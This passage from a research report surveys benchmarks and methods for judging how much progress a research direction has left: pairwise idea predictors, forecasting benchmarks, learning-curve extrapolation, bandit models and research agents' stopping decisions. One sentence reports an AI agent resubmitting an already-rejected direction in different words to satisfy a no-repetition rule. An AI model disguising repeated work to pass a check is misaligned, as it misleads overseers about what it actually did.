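Benchmark results are closer to research progress than citations are. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1 to predict which of two ideas would win on more benchmarks. They took both ideas from the same paper to keep the experimental conditions comparable, and dropped ties. With 6,000 training pairs and a tool for finding related papers, the system was right on 77% of 1,585 later pairs. Without the training, it did about as well as chance. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five experts got 22.

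Researchers often don't publish failed attempts, so published ideas are an unusual sample. Failures become more common when a direction runs out of large gains, so published pairs leave out some of the best evidence of a plateau. Wen and colleagues also tested their system on 33 unpublished projects by other researchers, each paired with its own baseline. They did this to rule out that the model had already seen the results, but such projects can also include failures that nobody would have published. The system was right on 21 of the 33 (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the system's ability extends to unpublished work.

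Even a perfect judge of this kind would not predict how much an idea improves results. Suppose the record on a benchmark is 80, and researchers test two new ideas in each of three research directions.

| Direction | Idea A | Idea B | A's gain over the record | B's gain over the record | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep | 85.0 | 84.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | A wins |
| Nearly flat | 80.1 | 80.0 | 0.1 | 0 | A wins |
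| Exhausted | 78.1 | 78.0 | −1.9 | −2.0 | A wins |

All three rows have the same label, although the first direction is worth pursuing and the third is not. The margin between the ideas is also the same, so even a judge that predicted it perfectly would not distinguish the directions.

Asking the judge for a probability doesn't solve this. In a standard model of paired comparisons,

P(A beats B) = σ(a − b)

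where a and b are the strengths of the two ideas and σ is the logistic function. If the direction's position on its curve adds the same amount g to both, the difference is (a + g) − (b + g), which is still a − b. Anything the two ideas share cancels out, just as the field's overall popularity does in the citation pairs.

*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) comes closer to measuring gains. Its 11,488 pairs of ideas come from public leaderboards, and each label refers to one benchmark. After training, a model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5.

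Mule and colleagues measured the gap between the two scores in each pair, but they used it only to sort pairs by difficulty. The trained model was right on 71% of pairs about one standard deviation apart and on about 85% of those two or three apart. These gaps are relative to the spread of scores on each leaderboard, so one standard deviation could be 5 points where scores vary widely and 0.1 points where they are close together. Predicting the gap in standard deviations would therefore not show how many points an idea gains.

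The trained models may also have learned to favour newer ideas. Most of them did so on the easiest pairs, and one often justified its choice by calling an idea more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. A newer entry is more likely to beat an older one while a record is rising quickly, but this preference becomes less reliable once the record flattens. The main test is unlikely to reveal the problem, because Mule and colleagues gave the training and test sets a similar mix of years.

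They also tested the models on other fields, using papers from 2024 onwards. The model that had scored 77.1% was right on only 45.7% of these pairs, about the same as GPT-5. This test changed the field and the period at once and included pairs with very close scores, so the drop has several possible causes.

### What researchers work on next

Other tests compare a model's ideas with what researchers went on to do. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduced IdeaForecastBench, in which a model reads the recent literature on a machine-learning topic and proposes five ideas. A second model checks whether papers from the next three to four months match the ideas in problem and method. The benchmark repeats this for 52 topics at 12 monthly dates, which makes 624 rounds.

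GPT-4.1 produced at least one idea with a match in 48.7% of rounds when it worked directly from recent abstracts, and in 75.6% when it first summarised the literature. The much smaller Qwen2.5-14B had the best result, at 95.4% of rounds, but only 55% of its individual ideas had a match.

These scores partly reflect how broad the ideas are. A forecast that researchers will improve retrieval for language models is almost certain to match a later paper. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each idea in a sample was, without showing it the later papers. About 41% of the most general ideas matched a later paper, compared with about 21% of the most specific. Qwen2.5's ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's, which may explain some of its lead.

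Li and colleagues state that a match doesn't measure scientific value and may be an incremental continuation of earlier work. This matters late in an S-curve, because a busy direction can produce hundreds of papers after its progress has flattened. A forecast of one more variant of a popular method would then likely be correct, but developing that variant could be a poor use of a year.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for whole populations of proposals. AI agents search the literature up to the end of 2025 and write research proposals, which the benchmark compares with papers from January to August 2026. The human level is how closely those papers match one another. Across more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, the agents reached about 26% of that level for the literature they cited and 18% for their ideas. Their proposals matched human papers much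 more often on the problem than on the approach.

A low score could mean the agents had found good directions people had overlooked. Zhong and colleagues tested this by asking 11 reviewers to rate 192 documents without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On a scale from 0 to 100, the reviewers rated the chance of success at 54 for proposals that matched a human paper and 47 for those that didn't. The 2026 papers scored about 71. This suggests a community's choices contain some information about value, although the ratings are expectations, not results.

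In one version of the test, agents could see how common each task and method had been in 2025 papers. This helps in judging a direction because crowding is a rough measure of effort. These agents had the lowest citation match in 19 of 24 comparisons. They also tended to cite a narrower range of papers than agents with an assigned topic, so they don't seem to have used the information to spread out. Agents that deliberately avoided crowded directions could have scored lower even if they were right, because the benchmark measures agreement with what people did.

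### Which direction will gain momentum

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that explicitly tests predictions about research directions. It has 500 tasks in four areas of AI, each with a collection of papers up to a cutoff date. In 125 of the tasks, the system chooses which of several directions is most likely to gain momentum after that date. Hidden labels such as "accelerating" and "steady" describe what happened next. Tian and colleagues derive these labels mainly from later papers, using signs of how methods, evaluations and obstacles developed. In the other tasks, the system identifies a bottleneck, ranks research options for a team, or chooses a suitable venue for a project.

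Four language models working without extra tools scored between 0.586 and 0.634, on a scale from 0 to 1, for how well their answers agreed with later developments. The best research agent built on each model scored between 0.637 and 0.657. These scores are averages across all four kinds of task, so they don't show how well the systems judge momentum.

In one failure, an agent ranking several research options put the evaluation of embodied AI systems, such as robots, last because the tools for it were immature. The reference answer ranked it first because the lack of tools was the most important bottleneck to remove. The agent had cited good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This failure is especially relevant to the early part of an S-curve, when progress is often slow because a new direction lacks tools. A judge that counts missing tools against a direction will tend to reject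 directions that are about to speed up.

### When popularity and returns come apart

Popularity can lag behind returns because researchers respond to results they have already seen. On the earlier logistic curve, the score rises from 2 to 12, 50, 88, 98 and almost 100. Suppose that in each period researchers publish ten papers for every point gained in the previous period.

| Period | Gain in score | Papers | Change in papers |
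|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 100 | – |
| 3 | 38 | 380 | Nearly four times as many |
| 4 | 10 | 380 | None |
| 5 | 1.4 | 100 | About a quarter as many |

In period 3, the number of papers accelerates although the gain has stopped growing. In period 4, the number of papers is steady while the gain falls by almost three-quarters. A judge that predicted these paper counts perfectly would classify the direction as steady in period 4, even though large gains were running out.

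Real research communities also have other reasons to stay in a direction too long. People have learned the methods and built the software, and a familiar benchmark makes small improvements easy to publish. Comparisons with weak baselines can make a stalled direction look productive, as they did in information retrieval.

A research direction can also become popular before it produces gains. A breakthrough in one area may lead people to try the same method elsewhere before anyone knows whether it works there, and new funding can have the same effect. The early growth in papers looks the same for directions that later produce large gains, once people have built datasets and tools, and for those that never do.

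A judge trained on community choices therefore predicts something closer to effort than to returns. That is still useful, because estimating the marginal return requires knowing how much effort people are putting in. But in the earlier example of medieval handwriting, such a judge would correctly predict the fall in activity and could wrongly rate the subject as having little left to offer.

### Whether any of these tests asks how much is left

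No judge in these six works estimates how much progress a direction has left. ForeSci's momentum question comes closest, since it distinguishes whole directions that speed up from those that don't. But an accelerating direction may be close to its limit, and a steady one may be producing steady large gains. The question also doesn't relate progress to the effort behind it.

Some related work does predict amounts. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites studies in which models predict the numerical result of an experiment, or how much a change in training will improve a benchmark score. Each of these predictions covers a single experiment or change. A judge of remaining gains would have to combine predictions for many changes, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

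Kanke's study shows how a threshold can make a label depend on the size of an effect. Six AI models read seven recent papers and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the models set a threshold for the result in advance and estimated the probability of passing it. For one paper, four sets of proposals included a test of whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size. Reviewers judged that all four results supported the idea, but only the three experiments with a threshold of 5 percentage points passed. The fourth had a threshold of 8 points and failed.

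The study also avoids the gap in published records, because other AI agents attempted every experiment, including those the proposers ranked last. The proposers' forecasts had an average squared error of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers passed. The proposers therefore showed modest skill at predicting whether a single experiment would pass, but they were less convincing at choosing between experiments. In 38% of cases, their first choice was the experiment that three AI auditors later valued most, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment they had written down first worked about as well as using their first choice.

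## How a judge could estimate how much a direction has left

Existing judges learn from labels that don't measure how much a direction could still improve. A judge trained on later gains would also need evidence about why a record has stopped improving. Some of that evidence exists before anyone knows the outcome, but most of it isn't in the record curve.

### Signals of position

| Signal | What it helps to separate |
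|---|---|
| Distance to a measured ceiling | A test with nothing left to measure, from a direction with nothing left to gain |
| Success rate of recent attempts | Attempts that failed, from attempts that nobody made |
| Gain per attempt, compared with noise | Small real gains, from lucky scores |
| Effort spent | A true limit, from a power law or a loss of interest |
| Transfer of gains to fresh tests | General improvement, from tuning to one test |
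| Whether new attempts differ in kind | An exhausted direction, from a narrow search |

The success rate is unreliable when there are few attempts. If one attempt in ten normally succeeds, ten attempts in a row will all fail 35% of the time even when nothing has changed, while thirty in a row will all fail only 4% of the time. The rate also doesn't measure the size of the successes. In the agent logs that Ji and Ding analysed, the size of successes fell much faster than their frequency.

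To compare gains with noise, the judge has to know how much scores vary across repeated runs of the same system. Suppose they have a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 0.28, so a gain of 0.1 could easily be luck. Averaging 32 runs of each version lowers the standard error to 0.05, but that many runs are practical for a small model and rarely for a large one.

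Even when a curve looks flat, a judge with a record of past effort can estimate how much more effort the next improvement would take. If the error fell from 8% after 100 attempts to 6% after 1,000, and the direction follows a power law, cutting the error by the same proportion again, to 4.5%, would take another 9,000 attempts. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what else those attempts could achieve.

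A judge can get an early warning that a direction may be flattening by checking whether its gains transfer to fresh tests. When people tune a system to one test, gains on fresh tests can stop while the official record is still rising.

Whether attempts differ in kind is the hardest signal to measure, because an old idea can be given a new description. In one task in *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to avoid repeating directions that had already failed review, but one agent submitted substantially the same direction twice in different words. A judge should therefore compare what each attempt changes in the system, not how its author describes it. This signal might have shown earlier that Safdar and Saadeldin's agent was searching too narrowly.

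### Combining the signals

Ott and colleagues' survey of record curves includes 241 that stayed flat and then had a burst, and 378 that rose early and then stayed nearly flat. A judge that knew only that a record had a long flat stretch might start with a rough estimate of 39% (241 out of 619) for the chance of a later burst.

Suppose the judge then finds a signal, such as thirty failures in a row, that is twice as common in exhausted directions as in those that later burst. The odds of a burst start at 241 to 378, or 0.64 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies these odds by the relative frequency of the signal, here one half, and gets 0.32 to 1, which is a 24% chance of a burst.

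A second signal of the same strength would lower the chance to 14%, but only if it were independent of the first. A low success rate and a small average gain often come from the same run of failures, so counting them as two separate signals would make the judge too confident.

These percentages illustrate the method but would be unsafe as forecasts. The survey sorted complete curves by shape, and the flat stretch comes at the start of one group and at the end of the other. A judge looking at a record that has already risen and levelled off would find few good comparisons among the 241. The counts also depend on what happened to land in each group:

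| Change to the sample | Chance of a later burst |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| 60 of the 378 flat curves burst after the data ended | 49% |
| 100 of the steadily growing curves had also paused for a long time | 47% |
| The survey left out 200 benchmarks that went flat and never recovered | 29% |

The added numbers are invented, but all three problems are probably real. A judge could build a safer sample by cutting off each record once it had been flat for, say, a year, and only then looking at what followed. That sample would also show how much more common each signal is in exhausted directions than in others.

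### Forecasting a curve from other curves

People who train neural networks face a smaller version of this problem. They try many settings, and because each training run may take hours or days, they want to stop hopeless runs early. A model's score over the course of its training is called a learning curve.

Domhan and colleagues proposed a way to extend unfinished learning curves in 2015. Adriaensen, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bayesian Learning Curve Extrapolation using Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, describe and improve on it. The method has four steps:

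1. Define a large family of possible curves by adding together standard growth formulas with different weights. One such formula is c − a × t^(−α), a power law that approaches the limit c as training time t grows.
2. Give each possible curve a weight according to how well it fits the scores so far.
3. Extend the curves to the end of training, which gives a range of forecasts with probabilities.
4. Stop the run if its chance of beating the best earlier run is below 5%.

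Suppose the best earlier run scored 80 and only two curves are possible, both equally likely at first. The low curve goes 60, 70, 73, 74.5 and ends at 75. The high curve goes 60, 69, 74, 77 and ends at 82. Measured scores have a standard deviation of 1 around the true curve. If the new run scores 60, 70 and 74, both curves fit equally well, so the run has a 50% chance of beating 80 and training continues. If the next score is 74.5, that chance falls to 4% and training stops.

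The second step is slow with a realistic family of curves. The most accurate conventional version took over 100 seconds per forecast. Adriaensen and colleagues instead generated 10 million artificial curves from three growth formulas, cut each off at a random point, and trained a neural network to predict the rest. The network, called LC-PFN, makes a forecast in less than a tenth of a second.

Adriaensen and colleagues tested early stopping on 53 real tasks. On 45 of them, it found equally good models two to six times as fast as training every run to the end. It failed on three image-recognition tasks, as did simpler rules that stop a run after a period without improvement. They think this is probably because the learning curves on those tasks had an inflection point, and none of the artificial curves resembled them.

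That failure matters for research directions, which often start slowly. A judge that had seen only curves that flatten would give up on a direction just before its steep part. The remedy is to build the family of possible curves from finished research directions, with slow starts and late bursts in realistic proportions. But LC-PFN was trained on 10 million curves, while Ott and colleagues' survey found only 1,079 usable ones, and those include record results but not failed attempts.

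### Pausing instead of stopping

A judge's mistakes matter less if its decisions are reversible. *Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Swersky, Snoek and Adams, 2014) introduced a method in which a program keeps about ten partly trained models and three new ones. The program forecasts where each model's error will level off, assuming roughly exponential decay towards an unknown final value. Each forecast also draws on the results of models with similar settings. The program then simulates the next result for each model and trains the one whose result should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. After a short period of training, it updates the forecasts and chooses again. The other models stay paused, and the program can resume any of them later.

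*In-Context Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) points out that freeze-thaw optimization requires training runs that can pause and resume, which is reasonable because developers routinely save partly trained models. A research group is harder to pause and resume because its members find other jobs and its software stops working with newer tools.

The 2014 method has no rule for ending the whole search. *Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (Vu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies the simple rule of continuing as long as the expected gain from the best next step exceeds its cost. This rule uses the marginal return, but it can end a search too early because a step may be worth taking for what it reveals.

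Suppose the next experiment has an expected gain of 0.5 points and uses resources worth 1 point. Under the simple rule, the search ends. But if the experiment also has a one-in-five chance of revealing a follow-up worth 10 points, which would itself use resources worth 1 point, that chance adds 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points on average. Continuing is then worth 0.5 − 1 + 1.8 = 1.3 points more than stopping.

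Vu and colleagues compared the rule with a version that looks two steps ahead, using three collections of recorded training curves. Looking further ahead helped on two of the three when steps required few resources. In most settings where steps required many, the simple rule did about as well. If research behaves similarly, premature stopping is a greater risk for experiments that require few resources than for those that require many.

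### Choosing where the next attempt goes

In a related problem, the multi-armed bandit, someone repeatedly chooses one of several options, sees only the reward from that option, and tries to collect as much total reward as possible. In the basic version, each option's average reward stays the same. Heidari, Kearns and Roth (2016), in *Tight Policy Regret Bounds for Improving and Decaying Bandits*, studied options whose rewards rise or fall each time someone chooses them, as workers' performance can improve with practice or decline with boredom.

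The version with falling rewards resembles a direction that is running out of gains. *Rotting Bandits* (2017) assumes that an option's average reward never rises with use. *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018) explains that if the rewards were known, the best plan would be to always take the highest next reward. Suppose one direction would yield gains of 10, 6 and 3 from successive attempts, and another 7, 5 and 4. With four attempts, the best order is 10, 7, 6, 5, which alternates between the directions. In practice, people must estimate the next gain from noisy past ones. Older results make the estimate too high, but the latest few may be too noisy to rely on alone.

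Other models assume rising rewards. In *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022), the reward is the level an option has reached, such as a model's current accuracy, and it rises with use or with time. These models usually assume diminishing returns. *Best Arm Identification for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2023) states the condition exactly. If μ(n) is the average reward after n uses, and γ(n) = μ(n + 1) − μ(n) is the gain from one more, then

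γ(n + 1) ≤ γ(n)

Assuming that no gain is larger than the one before it makes forecasting much easier, because the latest gain then sets an upper limit on each later one. This assumption fails on the logistic curve from the start of this report, where the first step adds 10 points and brings the score to 12. With three steps left, the assumption would allow a final score of at most 42, but the actual score is 98.

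The gains on that curve rise and then fall (10, 38, 38, 10 and 2), so neither assumption fits the whole course of a direction. The falling-reward model is reasonable after the inflection point, but a judge would first have to show that the direction had passed it.

Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, name investment in new technologies as one motivation for their work. Their rule picks an option at random and stays with it as long as

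reward after t attempts ≥ m × (t/τ)^α

Here τ is roughly the total number of attempts available, m is an estimate of the level the best option will reach, and α sets how long the rule keeps trying an option. When the condition fails, the rule drops that option permanently and picks another.

If m and τ are both 100, an option must have reached 25 after 25 attempts when α is 1, and 50 when α is 0.5. An option that follows the logistic curve, stretched over 100 attempts, is only at 12 after 25 attempts. Both versions would drop it, although it would reach 50 after 50 attempts and 88 after 75.

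Even with diminishing returns, the problem can be very hard. In the worst case that Blum and colleagues describe, all the options look alike at first, but only one keeps rising. With 100 options, the others flatten after about a tenth of the available attempts, and it takes roughly that long to recognise the good one, so there is time to examine only about ten. No method's expected total can then exceed roughly a tenth of the best possible total. Some methods do worse than necessary. *Rising Rested MAB with Linear Drift* (2025) reports that, in some cases, the 2022 algorithm for rising rewards falls short of the best possible total by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

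Blum and colleagues also show how to choose α from complete learning curves on earlier problems. A judge of research could similarly use complete progress curves from past directions to decide how patient to be, provided that future directions resemble past ones.

It is also hard to estimate how much a direction has left because research opportunities change with both use and time. A direction can run out of ideas because people have tried them, or lose its value because a rival group publishes first. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (2026) proves that any learning strategy can fail when the two kinds of decline are combined. Suppose, for example, that there are six periods, with time for one attempt in each. Direction A yields 6 points per attempt but may run out after three attempts. Direction B yields 3 points per attempt, but only during the first three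 periods.

| | A runs out after three attempts | A does not run out |
|---|---|---|
| Start with A | 18 | 36 |
| Start with B, then switch to A | 27 | 27 |

The right choice depends on whether A will run out. The only way to find out is to use A, and by then B has expired.

Research differs from these models in other ways. The list of options isn't fixed, since a direction like AlexNet's can become practical partway through. Progress in one direction can help another. An option that one group sets aside may still improve because other groups are working on it.

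### How research agents decide when to stop

Research agents have to make these decisions without a tested rule. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 in model credits for each. The unpublished papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both.

The agents gave up on individual ideas too quickly. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches to detecting changes in tabular data and rejected them all within 14 hours, mostly after small tests. Good ideas often fail small tests. If an idea raises accuracy from 50% to 53%, and the versions with and without it are each tested on 100 separate items, the version with the idea will score no higher about a third of the time.

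The same agents held on to their projects for too long. Their automated reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but both agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of starting again with a different approach. The agent that had rejected its six approaches still had 110 hours left, and used them to argue that no such detector could work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credits unused.

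Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the design may explain part of this, because the agents had to produce a paper and could not abstain. Two questions are also too few to show how common the behaviour is. A repeat of one question with a different model and software produced similar failures, but it ran out of credits in about two days. Both models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, now have stronger successors.

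Agents can stop when they have a clear target. In *AutoResearch* (2026), a system of several agents worked on three public machine-learning competitions and compared its progress with targets set in advance:

| Task | Measure | Start | End | Target | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Accuracy, higher is better | 0.822 | 0.843 | 0.830 | Expand |
| House Prices | Prediction error, lower is better | 0.2008 | 0.1251 | 0.120 | Revise |
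| Disaster Tweets | F1 score, higher is better | 0.763 | 0.805 | 0.835 | Stop |

The system stopped the last run because the final changes had brought only marginal gains and the target was still far off. This was a sensible use of two of the signals above. But the experiment ended there, so it doesn't show whether more attempts, or attempts of a different kind, would have reached 0.835. Testing whether the system stops at the right time would require continuing runs past the point where it would end them.

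Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, took the opposite approach by making it harder to change course. In their environment, called Station, six agents choose their own research directions. A supervising agent holds each agent to its choice for at least 60 rounds and refuses nearly all requests to switch earlier. Every 50 rounds, the agents also review their own work from the viewpoint of an outside expert. One possible review question is whether an agent is jumping between directions after a few failures or is stuck in a futile one.

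Du and Chung tested this with a published paper on planning in a game-playing AI system, withholding the paper's results from the agents. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the paper's 11 main findings on average. Without the supervisor and the reviews, they rediscovered 57.9%, and their projects lasted an average of 55.5 rounds, down from 67.0. Du and Chung ran each version only three times, and they removed the supervisor and the reviews together, so the separate effects are unknown.

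The test also favours persistence, because its question came from a successful paper and so there was something to find. A rule against switching would waste time on a question with no good answer. The rule addresses the haste with individual ideas that Kirgis and colleagues observed, but it could worsen their agents' reluctance to restart a failing project.

### An argument against giving up

Economic theory offers a reason to be patient even after many failures. Benkert and Letina (2025), in *Never-ending Search for Innovation*, model a researcher who looks for a breakthrough among many projects. At most one project works, and each is equally likely to be the one. Some projects cost much more than others, so the researcher starts with the cheapest.

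Suppose a direction has 100 projects and a 50% chance that one of them works. Each project then has a 0.5% chance of success. After 50 failures, the chance that any project works has fallen to 33%, but the chance that the next one works has risen to 0.67% because only 50 remain.

Benkert and Letina prove that if such a search is worth starting, it is never optimal to end it before the breakthrough. The remaining projects become more and more expensive, so the researcher examines fewer each period, and the effort shrinks towards zero but never stops. They conclude that outsiders should be cautious about advising a researcher to abandon a project, because apparent stubbornness may be a rational response to past failures.

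The standard bandit model of innovation leads to the opposite conclusion. In that model, a researcher keeps trying one project of unknown quality, each failure makes the project look worse, and at some point it is best to stop. Which conclusion applies depends on whether a failure rules out one possibility among many or is evidence against all of them. A judge would again need to know whether recent attempts differed in kind.

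The result also depends on assuming that all projects are equally promising. If researchers try the likeliest ideas first, the remaining ones may have a lower chance of success even after the update. The model also includes no rival direction, so the only alternative to searching is to do nothing, whereas a funder with a fixed budget has to compare the next attempt with the best use of the money elsewhere. The model's most useful lesson for such a funder is that a small amount of continued effort can be right for a direction that no longer deserves a large one.

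### What happens to the directions a judge rejects

A small amount of effort also has a second purpose, which is to keep a judge's rejections from confirming themselves.

Suppose a judge reviews 100 directions, of which 40 have large gains left. It rejects 50, including 15 of those 40. Nobody works on the rejected directions, so none of them improves. All 50 rejections will look right in the records, although 15 were wrong. If developers train the next version of the judge on these outcomes, it will learn that directions like those 15 have nothing left, and it will reject more of them.

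Measuring gains per unit of effort doesn't solve the problem by itself, because a direction with no attempts has no measurable gain per attempt. The training data should record its outcome as missing instead of zero.

The most direct remedy is to support some rejected directions at random. If funders pick 10 of the 50, about three should produce large gains, which would reveal an error rate of roughly 30%. Each of the ten would then represent five rejected directions in the training data. The estimate would be imprecise, with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, but funders would have no estimate without these ten. The choice has to be random because little could be learned about the other rejected directions if funders picked the ones they found most promising.

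### A fair test

Past records could show whether a judge has any skill before anyone relies on it. A fair test would have five steps:

1. Choose a past date and define each direction by what stays fixed within it, using only information from before that date. Include directions that people later abandoned.
2. Give the judge the attempts, scores, costs and papers available at the time. If it is a language model, its training data must also end before that date, or it may simply remember what happened.
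3. Ask for a probability forecast of the gain from a fixed amount of further effort, such as the next 100 attempts, on a scale that doesn't flatten near the ceiling.
4. Compare the forecasts with the gains that people actually made from that much effort. Set aside directions in which too little work followed, and report how many there were.
5. Compare the judge's errors with those of a baseline that assumes the recent rate of gain will continue.

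The baseline will be hard to beat on most directions, because rates usually change slowly. A judge is most useful at the turning points, when rates change quickly. All figures in the following invented example are gains per 100 attempts.

| Direction | Recent gain | Judge's forecast | Actual later gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still steep | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Starting to flatten | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
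| Slow start | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The baseline's forecast of 2.0 is closer than the judge's on the steep direction, but across all three directions the baseline has an average squared error of 1.54 and the judge 0.22. Records slow down even when attempts differ only by luck, so a judge could beat this baseline just by having learned that progress tends to slow. To check for that, the test should also include a baseline that assumes gains will shrink by a fixed share. Halving every recent gain gives an average squared error of 1.03 here.

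If a judge picks the better of two directions 60% of the time, the test needs about 100 independent pairs for the judge's lead over guessing to reach two standard errors. Directions from the same field and date aren't independent, because one breakthrough can change them all, as AlexNet did for methods based on hand-designed features. The pairs should therefore come from several fields and dates.

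Logs from research agents would allow a second version of the test. Researchers could pause a run at a random point, record the judge's forecast, and then continue the run regardless of the forecast. Continuing several times from the same point would show how much of the later gain was luck. Every direction would receive the planned effort, so none could fail because the judge's rejection had cut its effort short.
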